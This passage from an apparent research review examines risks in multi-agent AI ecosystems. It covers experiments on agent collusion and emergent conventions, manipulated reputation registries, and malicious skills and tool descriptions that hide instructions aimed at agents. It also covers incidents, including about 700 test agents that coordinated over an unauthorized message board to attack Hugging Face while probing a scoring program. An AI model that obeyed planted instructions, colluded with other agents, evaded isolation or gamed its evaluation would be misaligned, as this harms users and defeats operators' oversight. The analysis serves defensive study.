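The ranges overlap so much that the experiment can't show which instructions make collusion more likely. If the instructions made no difference and the four colluding runs were spread at random, one of the three sets would still get at least three of them about 23% of the time. The ten rounds within a run don't add independent evidence, because each price depends on earlier ones. Distinguishing reliably between collusion rates of 20% and 60% would take roughly 25 runs per set. Huang and colleagues suggest that collusion will increase as agents become more capable and more humanlike. But the experiment did not compare more and less capable agents, and three runs with one personality are too few to support the claim about humanlike agents.

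A few runs can show that collusion is possible, since one clear case is enough, but these may not be clear cases. The experiment recorded only prices, which could also rise because the agents were poor at pricing. The paper's formal definition of collusion requires that a seller who undercuts the others would lose in the long run because of how they respond. A direct test would be to force one seller to cut its price and check whether the others retaliate. The paper also calls the collusion "tacit", although the sellers could send each other messages.

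In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared many more models in teams that share a goal, such as allocating software tasks or transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in each team a private channel, without telling them to use it against the others, and measured whether the pair's results improved relative to the rest of the team.

The pair gained some advantage with 11 of the 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as unprompted collusion, but the count alone is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, which could explain an advantage without secrecy. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models, which chance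 would produce only about 1% of the time. Agents can form a coalition when told to, but the evidence that they do so unprompted is much weaker.

The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Without instructions to collude, signs of collusion in the pair's messages clearly increased with only two models. In other cases, agents wrote plans to collude but often didn't carry them out. An operator who reads only the messages, such as those on the message board that agents used in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, may therefore miss some coordination and flag plans that agents never carry out.

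### Conventions that no agent chose

Agents can coordinate without a plan. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five games and didn't know that it belonged to a group.

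Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference among the ten letters in their first game.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how such a bias can develop. Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game and 48.7% in its second, neither distinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% in its third. The model kept a letter that had worked and switched after a failure, but it favored M when both letters had failed. After trying M and then Q without a match, it chose M 85% of the time. Without a bias, it would have chosen Q 85% of the time after trying Q and then M, but it chose M 55% of the time. Agents therefore met M more often in later games, which made M a safer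 choice.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual ones. A test of a single agent with an empty memory would miss this bias. But the researchers traced its source by measuring how one agent responds to each likely history, so individual tests can reveal the bias if they include histories. These tests take much less computation than simulating whole populations, but testers have to guess which histories will matter.

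Some established conventions were also much easier to overturn than others. The researchers tested this by adding agents that always played the other letter. With Llama 3 70B, about 2% of the population, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention required 67% of the population. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

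The game rewards agents for matching their partner, whereas the Lisbon traveller gains nothing if other travellers' agents use the same flight-search tool. The result applies more directly to choices that both sides of a transaction must share, such as a payment method or data format. For those choices, an attacker might need to control only a few agents to spread an insecure option, though the number would depend on the model.

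### Roles in a group of identical agents

In some tasks, agents need to behave differently from one another to succeed. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number, and the sum must equal a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. Suppose the target is 300 and every agent guesses 25, for a total of 250. If each then adds 10, the total rises to 350, and if each then subtracts 10, it falls back to 250. They would hit the target if some agents adjusted more than others, for example if five added 10 and the other five kept their guesses at 25.

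Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a personality, with details such as an age, an occupation and values. In the third, agents had personalities and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Consistent differences between agents were more common with personalities and most common with the added instruction. In the third condition only, the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, a sign that the group's behaviour had become organised.

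The organisation had no clear effect on performance, because success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A further analysis suggested that the added instruction helped indirectly, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The roles were only partly self-organised, because the researcher supplied the personalities, and without them the differences between agents were mostly noise. The experiment shows that prompts can produce lasting roles among copies of one model, but it does not show whether those roles are useful or harmful.

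Adding more copies that react alike also made groups less successful. In 7,150 preliminary runs with three to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

### Copies of one model and mixed populations

In an open ecosystem, agents run on different models and serve owners with different interests. These experiments contain much less variety.

| Experiment | Participants | Mixture |
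|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | One agent with 30 services | The services imitate those of many providers, but one model simulates them all |
| Clarification pipelines | Agents in travel or trading roles | GPT-4o in the main runs |
| COLOSSEUM | Teams with a shared goal | Mostly one model per team |
| Naming game | 24 or more agents | One model per population |
| Guessing game | Ten agents | One model per group |

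*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, shared environments in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. Each step towards openness introduces new kinds of failure and puts more of the controls out of any one organisation's reach. The experiments mostly resemble the first setting, since one team wrote every agent's instructions and could see every message.

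Mixing agents from different developers could make a population safer or more dangerous. The agents might find it harder to settle on a convention or keep prices high, but one with a strong preference could also overturn a convention, as a single stubborn agent did in a group of 48. Agents from different developers can also behave similarly. In the earlier experiments on tool choice, five models from different developers favoured many of the same tools, and mixing three vendors' models in the freight market had no clear effect on concentration.

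A first test could use the naming game. Researchers would choose two models that prefer different letters, mix them in varying proportions, and record which letter wins and how long it takes. Ashery and colleagues propose studying such mixtures in future work. If one model's letter won even when few of the agents ran on that model, one developer's preferences could spread through a market in which most agents run on other models.

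## Measurements of public registries

Researchers have to examine what providers publish to estimate how many deceptive listings an agent is likely to meet, because experiments can show only how an agent responds to such a listing. Their estimates depend heavily on where they look and what they count as dangerous.

### Agent cards on 36 million domains

Anyone can search for A2A agent cards by requesting their fixed path from a long list of web domains. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did this for 36.1 million registered domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They kept only responses with all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires. That left 310 distinct cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

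Two annotators labelled each card from its text alone. They agreed on 300 cards and settled the other ten by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The card labelled malicious advertises Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description claims 94.7% accuracy and the widest protocol support in the industry, and says that for requests about crypto agents or blockchain analytics, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". That sentence could pass for advertising copy, but it makes sense only as advice to the model making the recommendation. It resembles the boast that brought a tool many extra calls in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues. However, nobody has shown that Einstein's card brought it any work. The malicious label also doesn't mean that the agent steals data or does its job badly, just as a benign label doesn't guarantee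 that an agent behaves well.

The count of 310 is a minimum, because the search would have missed cards on subdomains, in company registries or behind a login, and the check on required fields may have excluded cards written for earlier versions of A2A. Even if the true number were ten times higher, there would be only about 3,000 public cards across all kinds of task. An orchestrator that searched the web this way for five interchangeable flight-search agents might not find even one. Open discovery of agents through web domains has therefore barely begun, although more than 150 organisations back the protocol. The single malicious card is weak evidence of how common such cards will become, because attackers have little reason to publish cards while few orchestrators are looking for them.

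### Registered agents and their reviews

Far more agents appear to exist on public blockchains. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain and recording feedback about them, launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and reached Base and BNB Smart Chain a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and feedback record on the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

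Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base had a combined 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that named at least one service, roughly 12,000 agents in total. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the registrations. About 99,000 agents across the three chains had a usable description, but 77% of them shared just 50 texts. There were therefore more than ten times as many registrations as working agents.

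The reviews have similar problems.

| Chain | Feedback records | Reviewers | Rated agents | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 1,559 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 4,310 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 28,592 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

To flag coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers with a common source. A common source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a service that sets up accounts for many unrelated users could leave the same trace. The content of the reviews is also suspicious. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote an average of 387 records each, and many records share the same labels or contain text that looks like an unfilled template.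 The largest groups with a common source also went through long series of agents, repeatedly giving the same scores and labels.

### Why the scores can mislead an agent

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent picks the flight-search agent with the highest average score on one of these chains. That average may not measure anything in particular, because the standard sets no scale. On Ethereum, scores labelled "review" mix ratings out of 5 with ratings out of 100. On Base, some records use the score field for revenue in dollars, with typical values above 1,000.

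A single reviewer can also move the average to almost any value. If an agent has n scores with an average of m, one new score of

(n + 1) × t − n × m

changes the average to t. The most-reviewed agent has 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. The system accepts values far larger than that.

Limiting scores to a maximum of 100 would prevent this trick but not manipulation in general. An attacker who wants to raise the average to t would then need

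n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with four scores averaging 80 would need four perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents have few scores, so the median agent needs only one. On Base, submitting a score costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received 70 cents in payments, among those whose payments the researchers could identify, so even these tiny sums are worth far more than the cost of a fake review.

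The traveller's agent would also struggle to tell whether a reviewer had ever used the service. Depending on the chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the records include neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had not made the usual kind of payment for agent services during the study period. Some of them may have honestly reviewed a free service, but nothing in the record distinguishes them from reviewers who made up a score.

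The researchers found no significant correlation between the scores an agent received on different chains, so a good score on one chain is little help in predicting the score on another. If the scores reflected quality, an agent registered on several chains should do well or badly on all of them. The lack of correlation doesn't show that the scores are dishonest, because reviewers on different chains rate different things, such as personality on BNB Smart Chain and contract risk on Base.

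The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging over all reviewers and leaves each user to decide whose reviews to count. To do this well, agents need to know which reviewers to trust, but the specification relies on separate systems for rating reviewers, and these do not exist yet. If an agent instead ignored every flagged reviewer, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have no score, and the traveller's agent would again have to rely on the providers' own descriptions.

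Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An agent therefore cannot correct for manipulation by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

These percentages may not apply to other registries, because two-thirds of the agents with usable descriptions offer trading or other financial services for cryptocurrencies, a field that has long attracted automated accounts. But any registry that lets new accounts post unverified reviews almost for free can be manipulated in the same way.

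### How malicious skills reach users

Skills have spread much further than public agent cards. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *MalSkillBench* that ClawHub, the registry for the personal agent OpenClaw, lists more than 64,000 skills, and that the marketplace SkillsMP hosts over 1.6 million. They collected 703 malicious skills published on ClawHub. They started with skills named in security reports, searched for others by the same accounts or on similar topics, and recovered deleted ones from the histories of code repositories. Two researchers then checked each skill by hand.

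In 607 of the 703 skills (86.3%), the attack relies on a fake prerequisite. For example, a skill for Google Workspace includes instructions to first download a program called "openclaw-agent" from an outside address and run it. That program is the malware, so the skill's own code can be harmless. An agent loads a skill when the skill's description matches the user's request, and a familiar name such as Google Workspace may be enough to get it loaded. The harm then depends on whether the agent or the user installs the program.

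Two accounts published 569 of the skills (81%). The search method exaggerates this concentration because it looked for more skills from accounts already caught. The concentration still shows that the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one attacker can easily upload a hundred variations of a skill. The paper's abstract describes a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign as dominating the sample, but its detailed results attribute only 247 skills (35%) to that campaign.

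Only 12 skills targeted the agent itself instead of the user's computer or accounts. One changed the agent's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to collect other agents' instructions. Such skills may be rare, or they may be missing from the sample because security reports seldom cover them.

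The 703 skills do not show what share of ClawHub is malicious, because the sample includes deleted skills and the researchers searched for malicious ones instead of drawing skills at random.

### Three scanners, three different counts

A registry can scan everything it lists, so it doesn't have to start from known attacks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compares the results of three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. ClawHub also uses a language model, almost always GPT-5.5, to give each skill a final verdict based on the scanners' results and other information. The verdict was clean for 61.9% of the skills, suspicious for 37.8% and malicious for 0.3% (206 skills).

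| Scanner | What it examines | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and their reputation, using about 70 antivirus programs | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the powers a skill asks for | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Just one scanner flagged 81.9% of the flagged skills. Much of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags nearly half the registry. It accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged, but it also flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that static analysis flagged.

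The disagreement is clearer between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) but had only 586 in common. If they had flagged skills independently, about 340 would have overlapped by chance.

The scanners disagree partly because they check for different things. A SkillSpector flag often means that a skill has a lot of power, not that it misuses that power. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files got the highest risk score, but ClawHub judged it clean because it does this openly. A remote-control skill for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was judged suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

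The number of dangerous skills on ClawHub could therefore be 206, about 5,000 or more than 35,000, depending on which flags count. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how common malicious skills are, and they warn that the verdicts in the dataset are automated. People have independently confirmed that some of the skills are malicious, but the dataset omits those labels. VirusTotal's high figure in the last column of the table is partly due to the weight ClawHub gives its results when determining the final verdict. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, although they published the data so that others can examine it.

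The sample in *MalSkillBench* can be used to test VirusTotal independently of ClawHub's verdicts. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, mostly through fake prerequisites, but only three of the 33 that stole passwords or other credentials. A registry that counted malicious skills with VirusTotal alone would find the dominant kind of attack but severely undercount the others. Scanners are especially likely to miss skills whose harm lies in their instructions. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on confirmed malicious skills, including some from the ClawHavoc campaign, and found that some methods missed up to 89% of such cases.

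### Ox Security's figures

MCP servers are harder to count because they are spread across several registries. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) names six, so a total depends on which registries researchers include and how they treat duplicates.

The most recent figures come from Ox Security, which sells security products. Its November 2026 report covers 542,207 pieces of open-source software, including MCP servers, skills and ordinary code packages, that the company analysed between July and October. Infosecurity Magazine gives the main results but does not always make clear what the percentages refer to.

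| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning in MCP servers | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| MCP servers that run suspicious code when installed or loaded | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning in skills | 26% | Probably flagged skills |
| Skills that run suspicious code when installed or loaded | 0% | Probably flagged skills |
| Skills that tell agents to send data out | 44% | Probably flagged skills |
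| MCP servers with an identifiable source owner | 70% | Not stated |
| Running on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | Not stated |
| Malicious in the first version Ox saw | 82% | Not stated |

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. The 22% figure is the share of flagged servers that contain such instructions, not the share of all MCP servers. If Ox had flagged 2% of servers, the share among all servers would be about 0.4%. The actual share can't be calculated because Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged servers. As a vendor, Ox also benefits if companies see agent tools as dangerous.

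Ox's results for skills seem to conflict with those of Guo, Jia and colleagues, who found almost no prompt injection among malicious skills. Much of the difference may come from differing definitions of prompt injection. An instruction to download a fake prerequisite manipulates the agent through text but leads to ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* uses the Google Workspace skill to illustrate prompt injection, yet counts most skills of this kind as attacks through code. The 0% figure for skills is also less surprising given that code packages often run code during installation, whereas a malicious skill usually acts later, while the agent is working on a task.

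The figures without a stated base still suggest two problems. If a tool runs on its publisher's computers, outsiders can't confirm which code is running or notice when the publisher changes it. And if most malicious tools are malicious from the start, a check that looks only for changes since the first version will miss them. The 82% figure may be too high, because Ox could have missed an earlier, harmless version of some tools.

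### Listings are not choices

None of these studies measures how often agents choose the items they counted. A serious flaw in one popular tool could affect more users than a thousand malicious skills that no agent loads. Registry counts are mainly evidence of which tools are available, and even that evidence is incomplete, because an agent may search only one registry or see only the first few results.

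Payments to agents on Base come closest to evidence of use. Agents with identifiable payments had received $16.74 on average, but the median was 70 cents, so a few agents probably earned most of the money. They could have earned more because they were better, because they charged more, or because other agents were biased towards them. The payments don't show which other agents were available or whether a person or a model made the choice. The researchers also note that most of the work agents do leaves no trace on the blockchain.

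None of these studies uses logs of real selections, which would provide better evidence. Such logs would record the user's request, the tools on the shortlist, their order and descriptions, and the tool the agent called. Companies that run agents could collect this information, but they would have to remove personal data from the requests before sharing it. If a company also shuffled the shortlist for a random portion of requests, researchers could measure how many real bookings a flight-search tool gains from being listed first, and whether the biases found in experiments also affect the choices agents make for real users.

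## Reported incidents

An incident report can cover both a malicious tool's listing and the people and agents that used the tool. Each case involves two decisions: which skill, tool or extension to install, and whether to take the step that does the damage, such as running a downloaded program. A person or an agent can make either decision. If a person made both, the incident is weak evidence about how agents choose, even if the malicious item was made for an agent.

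### ClawHavoc

The first large campaign took place on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in four days around the end of January 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the security company Antiy's response team, Antiy CERT, says that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. The first malicious skill in the report's timeline appeared on 27 January, and mass uploads began four days later.

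Koi (2026), the security company that named the campaign, found malicious skills posing as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own software. Nearly all relied on a fake prerequisite, an extra program that the skill supposedly needed. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't look inside. On a Mac it was a command that, once pasted into the terminal, downloaded Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro, another security company, also found OpenClaw skills that delivered it.

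A person usually took the harmful step. Of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit, 338 depended on someone running the extra program. Antiy CERT describes the method as deceiving users through a document, and VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes setup steps addressed to users. Most of these users found and installed skills themselves. An agent with terminal access could have followed the same steps without help, but Koi does not say how often that happened.

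The other three skills needed no extra program. Two contained a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the skill searched a prediction market. The third posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys for paid AI services. An agent could therefore do the damage during a normal task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes the campaign in general as directing agents to find and send credentials, but this was the exception in Koi's audit.

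The number of people harmed by the malware is unknown, and Koi gives no victim count. Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious skills from one account were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. The download count doesn't show how many people were infected, because most ClawHavoc skills did nothing until someone ran an extra program.

Li, Wu and colleagues also report that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills. This is less certain than the rest, because Koi and VirusTotal, which examined the skills first-hand, do not mention it. It would have been feasible, because in a test the same month, described by Li, Wu and colleagues, the security firm Mitiga Labs published a skill with an inflated download count and reputation score on another marketplace, skills.sh. The skill then sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server.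 If ClawHavoc's operators inflated their counts too, the figure of 14,285 downloads is too high.

### Five counts of one campaign

Published totals for ClawHavoc differ mainly because researchers counted different things on different dates. OpenSourceMalware, which catalogues malicious software, counted one burst of uploads, while others counted what they found in the whole registry or under a single account.

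| Malicious skills | Date in 2026 | Counted by | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | 31 January to 2 February | OpenSourceMalware | One burst of uploads |
| 341 | 1 February | Koi | An audit of all 2,857 skills then listed |
| 314 | 2 February | VirusTotal | Skills from one account analysed so far |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Antiy CERT | Packages in ClawHub's history, from 12 accounts |
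| 824 | 16 February | Koi | Continued scanning as the registry passed 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT's count of 1,184, which accounts of the campaign often give as the final total, is 11 days older than Koi's count of 824. Antiy CERT searched the registry's history, including deleted skills, and counted packages, which may include several versions of the same skill. Koi scanned the registry as it grew, so it could have missed skills that were added and removed between scans. Antiy CERT's total is the better guide to how much the attackers uploaded, but Koi's first audit better reflects what a user browsing ClawHub on the day of the audit could have come across.

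Estimates of the share of malicious skills also depend on the threshold for calling a skill malicious. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, classified only 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) as likely to be malicious. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, the security company Bitdefender put the share at about 17% in the registry's first weeks.

The claims about single accounts are easier to reconcile. Koi attributes 335 skills to one campaign, not to one account. According to Antiy CERT, the account hightower6eu published 354 of the 386 skills uploaded on 31 January. Two days later, VirusTotal counted only 314 from the same account, probably because it was still working through the uploads, and it noted that the number was growing. By 5 February, hightower6eu had 677 skills and a second account had 390, together 90% of the 1,184.

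It is unclear how many attackers there were, because one person can open several accounts. OpenSourceMalware found that the skills it examined all used the same server, which suggests that one operation ran many of the accounts.

### A fake skill with a borrowed reputation

In June 2026, a security firm called AIR tested whether people would install a fake skill it had made (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR presented the skill as a tool that builds web pages for people without technical training, and submitted it to a public GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars. The skill was accepted after a few days and then appeared under the collection's star count. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

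A fake AI agent skill passed every scanner that AIR tried because the skill itself contained nothing harmful. It only pointed to an outside page, which AIR could change after the check. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the eventual payload was harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

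The figure of 26,000 agents comes from AIR itself. Li, Wu and colleagues write that AIR gained control of the agents, which is a stronger claim than saying it collected an email address. A criminal might have done more using the same method, but the test doesn't show how many of the agents would have obeyed a damaging instruction.

People chose this skill, many of them presumably after seeing the advertisement. The borrowed stars and clean scans may have reassured them, but no agent had to choose the skill over a rival. The agents later followed instructions from a page that could change without anyone approving the skill again. Many skills share this weakness. In another scan by AIR, which Li, Wu and colleagues cite, about 12% of 142,836 published skills referred to at least one outside source of instructions that might change.

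### Cloned skills that turned malicious

In July 2026, a criminal campaign used skills in which the agent itself took the harmful step. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it day by day. On 2 July the attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it on GitHub under a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills, which were still harmless, were collecting installs on skills.sh, a site owned by the cloud company Vercel.

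The attacker added malicious setup instructions on 11 July, when the skills already had a record of use. That day the leading skill was eighth on the marketplace's trending list, and six of the skills had 46,600 installs in total. Ox Security's figures suggest that most malicious tools are malicious from the start, so this waiting period may be unusual.

The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup document, which the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command downloaded a program that searched more than 100 places for passwords and access keys, then sent what it found to the attacker. Several skills referred the agent to one another, so an agent could start with a harmless-looking skill and reach the command through another. Zenity ran the skills in a test environment and saw the attacker's server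 deliver the program.

The install counter does not show whether developers or agents chose the skills. A developer may have mistaken the copy for the original, or an agent may have installed it while looking for Paperclip's skills. The skills also contained an instruction to treat skills.sh as the authoritative source of skills, which could have influenced an agent's later choices.

By 2 August the counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total, and individual skills had nearly 300,000 each. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes these as downloads of one family of skills, not unique users. If most users installed all six skills together, the total would represent fewer than 300,000 sets, and one developer could account for several of those. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were.

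The attacker also published two related malware packages on PyPI, the main registry of Python software. Defenders spotted the first within two hours and the second within one. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity found them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but users had to delete installed copies themselves.

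### A genuine name on a false update

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and stayed there for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), the people at risk were those who installed or updated the extension during those hours.

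The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code installed the attacker's key for remote login and opened a connection to the attacker's server. It also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that appeared to hold passwords or access keys. Remote login failed on many machines because the code contained errors and lacked the administrator rights to turn it on, but the attacker still received the machines' details.

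Early reports disagreed about where the file came from. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) stated that someone had compromised the official extension. OpenSourceMalware had found the malicious version on Open VSX, a public marketplace that serves Cursor and similar editors, but did not know how it got there. Cursor located the file in its own marketplace and found no evidence of a problem with the official distribution. Microsoft also examined the code, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic told Microsoft nobody had breached Anthropic's systems. The reports agree on what the code did but do not explain how the attacker published under Anthropic's name.

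Nothing in these reports suggests that an agent chose the extension. The developers had decided to use Claude Code, and some received the tampered version as an update. They had reason to trust the provider they picked, but the code they received came from someone else. An agent with no selection bias would have fared no better, because the tampered version carried the genuine product's name.

TrojanPony, a campaign that had grown to 487 repositories by 26 November 2026, relies more on appearances. Its operators are suspected of buying stars to make the repositories look popular. In the experiments on tool descriptions, claiming that a tool had many users barely affected GPT-4.1's choices, whereas shopping agents did respond to the number of reviews. Purchased stars might therefore work best on people, or on any registry that ranks items by popularity. The repository count measures the attackers'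 activity and doesn't show how many victims there were, if any.

### Agents that attacked together

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. The attack did not involve a malicious listing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

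In this incident, agents made the decisions and a real company suffered the harm. The messages they exchanged are also evidence that the agents responded to one another rather than making the same mistake separately, so the incident is stronger evidence of coordination than the pricing experiment. It does not show how much the message board contributed, which would require rerunning the test without the board.

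The incident is poor evidence about open markets, because one laboratory ran all the agents in the same evaluation. Agents with different owners could find it harder to coordinate, but their coordination could also be harder to stop. OpenAI could shut down its own agents, whereas no single party could shut down all the agents in an open ecosystem.

### From cases to rates

A case report can show that a harm is possible and how it unfolds. For example, Zenity's timeline shows skills gaining a reputation before they turned malicious, which a single scan of the registry would have missed. But a case report cannot show how common the harm is, because nobody reports the similar choices that ended well. The marketplace cases also give no count of people harmed, only figures for uploaded skills, displayed installs, agents that a firm says it reached, and users who might have been exposed.

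The number of articles about a case is not much help either, because many repeat one company's investigation. Several of the companies that investigate these cases, like Ox, also sell protection against the threats they describe, so they have a reason to publish the largest number they can defend.

Li, Wu and colleagues collected seven documented incidents involving skills. Only two, ClawHavoc and the cloned skills, were criminal campaigns. The other five were researchers' demonstrations and tests, or software flaws they had found. None of the seven involved a malicious skill spreading from one agent to another.

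None of the marketplace cases clearly shows an agent comparing several options and picking the malicious one, as agents did in the laboratory attacks. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because someone would have to notice the bad choice and have a record of it. In Mitiga's test, the theft of an entire codebase left the audit log empty. Less dramatic harms are even harder to detect. If the Lisbon traveller's agent always used the first flight tool in its list and paid 20 euros too much, the traveller would have no reason to suspect anything, and the four providers that lost the booking would not know that the agent had considered them. Incident reports will therefore include far more password thefts than unfair choices, however common each is.

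## Controls and the conflicts between them

Most controls on agents' choices have side effects. For example, a check that kept password thieves off ClawHub would not help the four flight-search providers that an agent overlooks, and it would hurt them if it wrongly rejected their tools.

The traveller's agent could use all the main controls when booking the Lisbon trip. Before considering a flight-search tool, it could test whether the tool is dangerous (an admission check) and confirm who published it (signed identity). It could also look up other users' experiences with the tool (reputation). If several tools remained, the agent could pick one at random (randomised choice), send it only the route and dates (limits on permissions and data), and ask the traveller before paying (human approval).

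### Controls without a common governor

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them. A company that governs every agent in a system can impose all of them. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on common terms, joint tests and a way to settle disputes. The marketplace's software can enforce some of this, for example by delaying payments so that people have time to object. In an open environment, nobody can make the others take part.

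| Control | What remains of it when no party governs all the agents |
|---|---|
| Admission checks | Operators can vet tools for their own agents, and registries can vet their own listings, but neither can remove a bad tool everywhere |
| Signed identity | Covers only those who choose to adopt a common standard |
| Reputation | Weak, because one operator can pose as many |
| Limits on permissions and data | Work fully, because the operator sets them for its own agent |
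| Randomised choice | Works fully, for the same reason |
| Human approval | Works for the operator's own agent, but often can't undo a deal or recall data |

An operator can randomise an agent's choices without anyone's cooperation, though the framework does not discuss this. The controls that hold up best are those an operator can apply alone, and they mostly limit the damage from a bad choice. Identity and reputation controls, which would help an agent decide whom to trust, require others to participate.

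Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent and tool as potentially hostile, even if it seems cooperative. Good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent can act honestly until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. In one social-deduction game they cite, agents playing the deceiver won 70% of the time, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

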